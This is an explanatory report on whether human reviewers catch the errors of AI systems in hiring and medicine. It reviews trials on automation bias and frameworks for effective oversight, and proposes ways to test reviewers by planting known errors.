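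Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers within a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group had no AI. Another received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The third received advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which kind of system they had, and warned the third group that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

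The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women to otherwise similar men. The fair system removed this preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

The professionals absorbed some of the AI's bias even though they didn't follow it blindly. When it clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so they also ignored much of what was useful in it. An employer shouldn't assume that recruiters who often disagree with a system are protecting applicants from its bias.

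The experiment simplified hiring a great deal. Adding up numbers isn't much like a real job, and the professionals saw six facts about each applicant instead of a CV. But follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest that real workplaces could be worse in one respect, because these professionals put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

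The centre's EU Policy Lab concludes in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that organisations need to deal with human and machine bias together, instead of relying on individual reviewers. It recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is easier to measure in medicine than in recruitment, because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

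When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82% to 46%. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

A language model can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free advice scored 85%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the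 errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they were planted, the drop on those cases was about twice as large.

Using the AI's advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

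That missing comparison matters because people on their own often make the same mistake as a machine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The doctors could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses in some consultations, while in the others the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden.

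The doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion 56% of the time when they could see it and 39% of the time when it was hidden. They presumably matched hidden suggestions because the cases were misleading for doctors and machine alike, so automation bias does not account for all of the 56%. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and with only 13 doctors the trial leaves open how much they over-relied on the assistant.

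Overall, the assistant helped doctors. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with it, compared with 62% without it. But the doctors without it could not look anything up, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage over normal practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### What language models changed

Early trials found that doctors gained little from using a very capable language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared access to GPT-4 with conventional resources such as reference works. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher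 than the doctors without it.

Doctors did better with a more structured way of working. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that wrote its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before seeing any AI output (the baseline) and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The AI alone again scored highest, but this time its lead over the doctors using it was not statistically significant.

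In the second group, the AI in effect reviewed the doctor's work. After reading its comments, doctors improved their final diagnosis and planned next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12, a much better record than many human reviewers of AI have.

These trials are more encouraging than earlier evidence in one way, because they show that language models can help doctors substantially. But the doctors still did not clearly outperform the model, so there is little evidence that their review made its answers more accurate. Newer models are more capable than GPT-4. If they make fewer mistakes on such cases, reviewers have to be even more selective about when to override them.

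Written test cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Doctors may also over-rely on the model less in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes which doctors had received a chatbot's help. They did little better than chance. This is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments, though the result would have been the same if they had ignored it.

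### Should the reviewer judge first?

Carla, the recruiter who picks her own 60 applicants before seeing the ranking, has the strongest legal claim to a meaningful review. Everett and colleagues found no sign that judging first also makes reviewers more accurate. The overall difference between doctors who judged first and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first was not significant, and those who saw the AI's opinion first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

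One reason may be that the AI's second opinion wasn't fully independent. The researchers instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but judging by the transcripts, the answer seems to have influenced it anyway. An employer that wants two independent opinions should keep the recruiter's choice out of the system until the ranking is finished.

The AI's advice in the trial also contained no planted errors. Judging first is mainly meant to protect people from a wrong output, and that benefit could be larger with a worse system.

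### Showing uncertainty and explaining the output

A system can display its confidence in each output so that reviewers check doubtful cases more closely. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

A more elaborate version worked in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

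The ratings came from three language models from different families, which may explain why they helped more than a system's confidence in its own answers. A model may well give a wrong answer with high confidence, while another model might flag the mistake. But if all three miss the same error, the traffic light will be green when it should be red. The doctors received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

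Explanations have had mixed results. They made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, and they can backfire if a reviewer takes the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

The format of a system's advice may affect how accurate reviewers are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working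 without AI. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time.

Some of the benefit probably came from better answers rather than better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in an analysis that controlled for correctness, but it was not significant when the analysis was limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

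The trial also shows that reviewers can reject an error without correcting it, and only corrected errors count towards *c*. Radiologists who saw the reasoning departed from about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and fewer than 10% of the correct ones. That ratio is at least 7, well above the 4 required for a system with a 20% error rate. Yet the model alone was more accurate than the radiologists, so many of them must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which can't happen with a yes-or-no decision.

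### Feedback, training and working conditions

Reviewers may need to find out when they were wrong before explanations can help them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

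When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.3, although the margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust a system without being told when it was wrong.

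In recruitment this is hard to arrange. An employer sees how its hires perform but never learns how rejected applicants would have done. It could interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants so that recruiters learn something about the good candidates the software misses.

Training alone does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any. Practising on the system they will supervise, with examples of its typical mistakes and immediate feedback, might help reviewers more than general lessons about AI.

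There is less evidence on workload and accountability. None of the language model trials described here randomly chose some reviewers to get more time, get fewer cases or answer for their decisions. Cusacovich and colleagues examined whether recent workload changed the assistant's effect, but 13 doctors are too few to settle this.

More time should help a reviewer like Ben, who has 40 seconds per application, because he can't correct the system's error on a CV he hasn't read. But he could also use the extra time to find reasons to override correct decisions, so an employer would have to measure both effects.

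Accountability can also work in either direction. If Ben has to justify only the decisions he changes, he has a reason to change nothing, and both *c* and *f* will fall. If he has to justify a random sample of all his decisions, including those where he agreed with the system, approving without reading becomes riskier for him.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving people and AI different parts of a task instead of having both make the whole decision. The ranking system, for example, might check whether applicants hold the required licence, while recruiters judge their experience. Only three of the 106 experiments had tried dividing tasks this way, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

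### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Even a competent reviewer may lose skill if the system does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the tool arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was an observational study, so the fall might have another cause, such as different patients or a heavier workload.

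A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
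| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last, and so no evidence that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the tool.

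The Norwegian trial is stronger in that it was planned in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. But it was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The two studies also measured different things, so it is too early to say whether AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps.

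A loss of skill would be particularly harmful to oversight because reviewers would not notice it until the system failed and somebody had to take over. Hospitals and employers can guard against this by having reviewers handle some cases without the system and tracking the results.

### Who gets the blame?

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do more harm than leaving it out of the law. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. As quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Green thinks these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

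If that assumption is false, the policies fail to protect people and also, in Green's words, "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". For example, a public agency that wants to use a flawed system to detect benefit fraud can point out that an official reviews every case. This reassures critics and the agency adopts the system, but the official then misses most of its mistakes. Without the official, the agency might have had to fix the system or give it up.

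The official can also end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

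One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and it handed over control when flying was hardest, but much of the public discussion blamed the pilots.

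Ben could be in a similar position. The software company's contract might leave the final decision to the recruiter, and the employer's records would show that Ben approved every rejection. If an applicant proves discrimination, both companies can blame Ben, even though he had too little time to check the rejections and no way to see that the system marked down career gaps.

Green proposes shifting the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. For the fraud system, the agency would have to present evidence that its officials catch enough errors, and overturn few enough correct decisions, for their review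 to help.

This would stop agencies from using an untested reviewer as a reason to approve a bad system. It would also be slow and expensive, and a small town might not be able to afford a study for each tool it buys. Green wrote about government, where democratic approval makes sense. A private employer has no equivalent to that approval, though a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

### The case for keeping people involved

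Berger and colleagues argue that a single session without feedback prevents participants from learning when to rely on the AI, so experiments run this way may underestimate what an experienced reviewer can do. This is a good reason to run better experiments, but it isn't yet evidence that reviewers succeed in practice, where many of them also get no feedback.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that human oversight is "not a panacea" and that reviewers often lack time, training or authority. They still consider it a crucial part of governing AI for three reasons connected with fairness: people can correct some bias and error, be held responsible, and take individual circumstances into account.

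The argument from responsibility is that a person has to answer for what an AI system does, because the system can't be sued or deterred by punishment, but that person need not be the reviewer. A court can hold an employer liable for an automated rejection even if no recruiter saw it. Corrêa and colleagues themselves criticise the AI Act for putting too much weight on the appointed overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", and too little on how the organisation arranges their work.

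People can also be useful without improving on a system that works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three aims for oversight, from least to most demanding: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the system could alone. Experiments that compare average accuracy mostly test the last aim. A doctor who can't improve on a diagnostic system's answers may still be essential when it breaks down, if the doctor has kept in practice.

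The strongest argument for human review is that it helps in unusual cases. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student whose marks are falling. A system that applies fixed standards takes only the poor results into account, whereas a teacher who talks to the student may learn about an undiagnosed learning disability or younger siblings who need care, and can offer support or another form of assessment. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

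Many experiments can't measure this benefit because they give the person and the AI the same information. Gaudeul and colleagues did this deliberately, so their recruiters had no information about an applicant that the system lacked.

The break-even condition shows how valuable extra information can be. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 decisions intervenes in only 15 cases, each time after learning an important fact that the system lacked, such as that an applicant's career gap was due to illness. The reviewer corrects 12 errors and overturns three correct decisions, so errors fall from 50 to 41. This reviewer catches only 24% of the errors, compared with 40% in the first example, but leaves nearly all the correct decisions alone.

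It is hard to tell this reviewer apart from one who merely claims to know better. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also believed they were good at judging an applicant's specific situation, yet they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. An employer could ask recruiters to record the new fact behind each override. A colleague can check a reason like "she was in hospital for two years", but not "she didn't seem like a good fit".

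## How can oversight be tested, and why does that take several disciplines?

A test of human oversight should show whether the people overseeing a system reduce the harm it would otherwise do. It has to cover the reviewers, the software and the working conditions together. If a recruiter with a free day catches most of the ranking system's mistakes, an employer still doesn't know how many Ben will catch at 40 seconds per application.

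Testers can check whether reviewers have what they need, such as a working override function. They can also show reviewers some wrong outputs and count how many the reviewers correct.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

What reviewers need is the subject of a paper by a team from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

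- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. They don't need to know everything.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
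- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the override to remove applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If Ben has too little time to notice an error, he isn't responsible for missing it, and his employer can't present him as an effective safeguard. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

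Intentions can fail without anyone being malicious. An employer might tell a recruiter to invite only the best candidates and also to correct unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the recruiter can't fully do both.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers power and knowledge fairly well, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions. They also point out that its list includes understanding a system's output but not its input. A recruiter might interpret a score correctly without knowing that the software read only the first page of the CV.

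Sterz and colleagues deliberately left open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in their definition, because a pump operator and a recruiter need different knowledge and powers. But they count knowledge as sufficient if it is enough to achieve the purpose, so an inspector can't tell from the definition whether Ben knows enough, and to find out, somebody has to watch what he does when the system is wrong.

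### What other accounts add

In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. A well-rested, attentive recruiter has self-control but may still lack agency if her manager punishes overrides.

This change puts more of the burden on the employer, as do most of the measures the EDPS recommends: enough time, decent working conditions, training on real failures, and regular external audits. The EDPS cites Robodebt as an example of what can go wrong. This Australian system matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory reject a wrong notice and understood enough to do so, but management set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

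In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hiring example, a system scores recorded video interviews. It transcribes speech less accurately when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager can spot a garbled transcript, but it takes a technician with aggregate data to notice that a whole group scores lower. A compliance officer then judges whether the difference is a fairness problem.

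A test of the hiring manager alone would therefore miss a failure by the technician. Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who does what. When they filled it in for the hiring case, they noticed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They tried the template in three more fields, including air traffic control. This shows that experts can use it to find gaps in an oversight plan, but they didn't measure whether using it improved anyone's oversight.

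The philosophical account covers more than the reviewer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is mainly about weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control, for example if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They set two conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

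Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. One image classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow instead, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. A tester could expose this by showing it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a tester could submit the same application to the ranking system with and without a career gap and see whether the rank changes.

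Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know the ranking marks down career gaps but assume recruiters will correct this, while Ben accepts he is responsible but believes the ranking is fair. Neither the engineers nor Ben meet both parts of the condition, and a tester who interviewed only the engineers or only Ben might not notice.

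Under this account, a designer can exercise control long before the system runs, and nobody has to approve each decision. Control in this sense doesn't require good intentions either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, though Sterz and colleagues would call an overseer with such aims ineffective.

### Checklists or experiments?

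*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company complies with Article 14. An auditor could work through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer is adequately trained, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect problems and intervene correctly.

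A checklist is cheap, and a small company can complete one without hiring a psychologist. But, like the expert group's assessment list, it can confirm that training took place without showing that anyone learned from it. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, since an auditor could always add another item about skills or shift length. Without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

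Experiments measure what people do, but running them takes time and expertise. The results may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues add that a reliable conclusion often requires several studies.

| Condition | What a checklist can confirm | What an experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Recruiters have permission to override the ranking | How many of their corrections reach the final shortlist |
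| Epistemic access | They have completed training on the system's limits | How many wrong recommendations they recognise |
| Self-control | Their workload stays within a set limit | Whether they miss more errors late in the day |
| Fitting intentions | Their job description includes correcting unfair results | Whether they correct errors less often for some groups of applicants |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, because reviewers may still miss most errors when every box is ticked. For high-risk uses, it would be safer to treat the checklist as a first stage. An experiment is pointless if recruiters can't override the ranking at all, but if they can, only an experiment will show whether they do it at the right times.

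The software company and the employers could also share the cost. The company could test each version of its interface on a large group of recruiters, and each employer could run a smaller check on its own staff. The draft European standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, which might eventually require tests like these.

### Planting errors

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, but this figure is ambiguous, like any override rate. Testers can plant known errors to measure how well reviewers catch them.

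For the ranking system, a test could have four steps:

1. Experienced recruiters from outside the company agree on the right recommendation, interview or reject, for 1,000 applications.
2. Engineers make 100 of the recommendations wrong, imitating mistakes the system really makes, such as overlooking a foreign nursing licence.
3. The employer's recruiters review all 1,000 on their usual screens and in their usual time.
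4. The testers count how many planted errors the recruiters correct and how many correct recommendations they override.

Suppose the recruiters correct 40 of the 100 planted errors. The 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 100, this is 0.096, or about 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Halving the margin would take 400 planted errors.

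The real margin is likely to be wider, because some recruiters are better than others. If ten recruiters each see ten planted errors, and two results from the same recruiter have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the margin becomes about 13 points. Using more recruiters, with fewer errors each, would narrow it.

Suppose the recruiters also override 18 of the 900 correct recommendations, or 2%. Review then reduces the number of errors from 100 to 78, because the recruiters miss 60 and add 18. But the testers planted far more errors than the system normally makes. If it is usually wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors. At the same rates, the recruiters would miss 30 of them and add 19, leaving 49, so review would make almost no difference in practice. The testers should therefore apply the two rates to the system's normal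 error rate instead of reporting the raw totals.

The rate of wrong overrides also has a margin of error, here about 0.9 percentage points either way. The break-even point is about 2.1%, so the test can't establish whether review helps or harms.

A second team that corrected 60% of the errors but overrode 6% of the correct recommendations would raise the total from 50 errors to 77 at the normal error rate.

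Gaube and colleagues recommend treating monitoring as a signal detection task. Psychologists use such tasks to measure separately how well people tell two things apart and how readily they raise an alarm. The usual measure of the first is *d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrong override rate), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both teams have a *d*′ of about 1.8, so the second team is no better at recognising errors but objects more often. Its manager should ask for stronger reasons before an override. Improving either team's *d*′ would probably take better information, training or more time.

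The testers should then find out why errors got through. Some recruiters may not have noticed them. Others may have noticed but feared their manager's reaction, or made a correction that the software failed to save. A single catch rate doesn't distinguish these problems, which need different remedies.

### Making the test realistic and fair

Testers can easily make planted errors too obvious. If the software recommends a lorry driver for a surgeon's post, almost any recruiter will notice. If testers use only cases on which all the experts agree, they may also leave out the difficult ones where review matters most. They could report results for clear and disputed cases separately, and for disputed cases measure only how far the software's recommendation changes recruiters' decisions.

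Fairness is particularly hard to test because, as Langer and colleagues note, there may be no right answer to check against. Testers can still plant a specific fault. For example, they could make the software reject an applicant with a career gap but not an equally qualified applicant without one. A recruiter who sees the two applications on different days has little chance of noticing a pattern, so the testers should also give the technician a month of results containing many such pairs.

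Planted errors should also be rare, since people who find one in every ten cases will start looking for them. If 2% of recommendations contain a planted error, recruiters have to review 5,000 applications to see 100 of them. At two minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or 17 hours for each of ten recruiters. That is a lot of time for one test, but it is manageable if the employer spreads it over a year of normal work.

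Planting errors in normal work could make a real applicant miss out on an interview, which is the kind of harm AESIA wants to avoid by keeping forced errors to test environments. Threat image projection, an airport security technique described by the EDPS, is a possible compromise. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed each one.

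An employer could similarly add fictional applications to the queue. Once the recruiter had decided, the software would reveal the test, remove the fictional applicant and return any interview place to a real applicant before sending any emails. Altering the recommendations for real people would be harder to justify, even if the software later restored the originals, because a delay or technical fault could harm someone who never agreed to take part.

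The recruiters have interests too. An employer that secretly scores its staff may break data protection or employment law, and will lose their trust. If it punishes recruiters for missing errors, they will protect themselves by overriding more recommendations, including correct ones. It is better to tell them they will be tested, but not when, and to use individual results only for feedback.

People take extra care when they know about a test, which is an advantage if testing is continuous but makes the result of a single announced test less reliable. Testers can compare that result with ordinary working records. If recruiters spent 90 seconds per application during the test but normally spend 40, the catch rate probably overstates what they usually achieve.

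Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and better test design can't remove this limit. A reviewer who reliably spots overlooked licences may still miss a new fault that appears after an update.

### Why one discipline is not enough

Any one profession working alone would probably design a bad test. Computer scientists know how the ranking system fails and can insert realistic faults, record what happens and undo the effects, but they might test students in a quiet room, with no manager and no deadline. Psychologists would recognise that problem and know how to separate good judgement from mere suspicion, but they can't say whether a particular nurse is qualified for a post in intensive care. The test needs an experienced nurse or recruiter to judge that.

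Lawyers help decide what to count. Overlooking a licence and rejecting someone because of a career gap are both errors, but the second may also be unlawful discrimination, so a single catch rate for both could hide the more serious failure. Lawyers also have to establish whether the employer is legally allowed to run the test. Applicants can describe what none of these experts has experienced, such as how a career gap caused by a hospital stay looks in an application.

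### The emergency calls in Copenhagen

An AI system that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen is one of the few to have gone through both a randomised trial and a broad assessment by several disciplines. It is designed to recognise cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping, so that the dispatcher can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cases.

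Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the system's alerts helped. Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number generator decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers analysed 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also no faster with alerts.

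The software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In the group with alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests that the software had flagged, which a test of the software alone would have counted as successes.

The dispatchers can't simply be blamed, because they had little help in telling a good alert from a bad one. More than four in five alerts were false, and according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool didn't explain its predictions. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has and who else is waiting for one, which emergency doctors and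 public officials are better placed to judge than statisticians.

The trial also had a limitation that makes its result less discouraging than it looks. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but it included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those. Even perfect use of the alerts could therefore have added only 9.5 points. The margin of error around the observed difference is about four points either way, so the result is consistent with a useful benefit of several points or with none at all.

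Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, examined the same system more broadly using the Z-Inspection method. Their team included philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. They wanted to apply the EU expert group's guidelines to a real case because they considered the group's assessment list too static and too detached from any particular field.

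The method has three phases. In the first, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, choose the team and decide what the assessment will cover. In the second, the team works through scenarios of how people use the system, and members describe possible problems in their own words. They then match these problems to the guidelines' four principles and seven requirements, and check the claims made for the system. In the third, the team makes recommendations and, where necessary, arranges continued monitoring.

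It is sensible to let experts describe their concerns in their own words first, so that the others hear each concern before anyone has to fit it into an official category. A doctor might worry that the software understands frightened callers less well, while a lawyer might ask whether callers know that software is listening. When the team later matches these concerns to the official categories, it has to agree on what each problem is, whereas without this step it might end up with only a collection of separate opinions.

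The assessment was only partly independent. Zicari and colleagues call it a self-assessment that independent experts carried out jointly with the system's main stakeholder. Two of the paper's 40 authors, Blomberg and Christensen, had led the trial. Their involvement gave the team knowledge that outsiders would have struggled to get, but a regulator would want someone else to confirm the conclusions.

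The broad team in a Z-Inspection can notice that dispatchers might ignore alerts, or that nobody has asked what harm false alerts might do to other patients, but it can't learn through discussion how often dispatchers ignore alerts. The trial measured this, but it covered only the outcomes its designers had chosen in advance. Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended without showing a clear benefit, so later monitoring of how dispatchers responded to alerts was especially important.

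### Current research and its difficulties

Much of the recent work on testing oversight comes from a small network of researchers. TRR 248, the Center for Perspicuous Computing, is a German research programme on making computer systems understandable. It partly funded the work of Sterz and colleagues and supported several members of Gaube's team. That team grew out of a seminar on human oversight in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met there for most of a week, and the seminar led to the three-layer framework and the template.

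So far this network has produced more definitions and design advice than measurements of oversight in practice. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that considerable empirical research is needed to establish how some of the 16 factors they list, which include time pressure and job design, affect the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research into what makes jobs satisfying, and suggests that motivating work could encourage fitting intentions. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows how many more errors overseers would catch if their jobs were better designed.

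The agreement between these publications is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Langer and Baum co-wrote the four conditions, the paper on compliance testing and the 2026 framework, and the EDPS builds on the four conditions. A group with different assumptions might have produced a different list.

Even within the network, researchers define "effective" differently. Sterz and colleagues consider overseers effective if they meet the four conditions, while Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A recruiter could seem to meet all four conditions and still make the shortlist worse. The two groups would then have to decide whether the recruiter had failed or the conditions were incomplete.

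Experiments in real workplaces could help settle such questions, but they are hard to arrange. Employers may not want a record of how many errors their staff miss, since a rejected applicant could use it in court. The software may also change before the researchers publish. In a simple but useful first trial, researchers could give some recruiters 40 seconds per application and others two minutes, plant the same errors for both groups, and compare how many errors each group corrects and how many new ones it adds.

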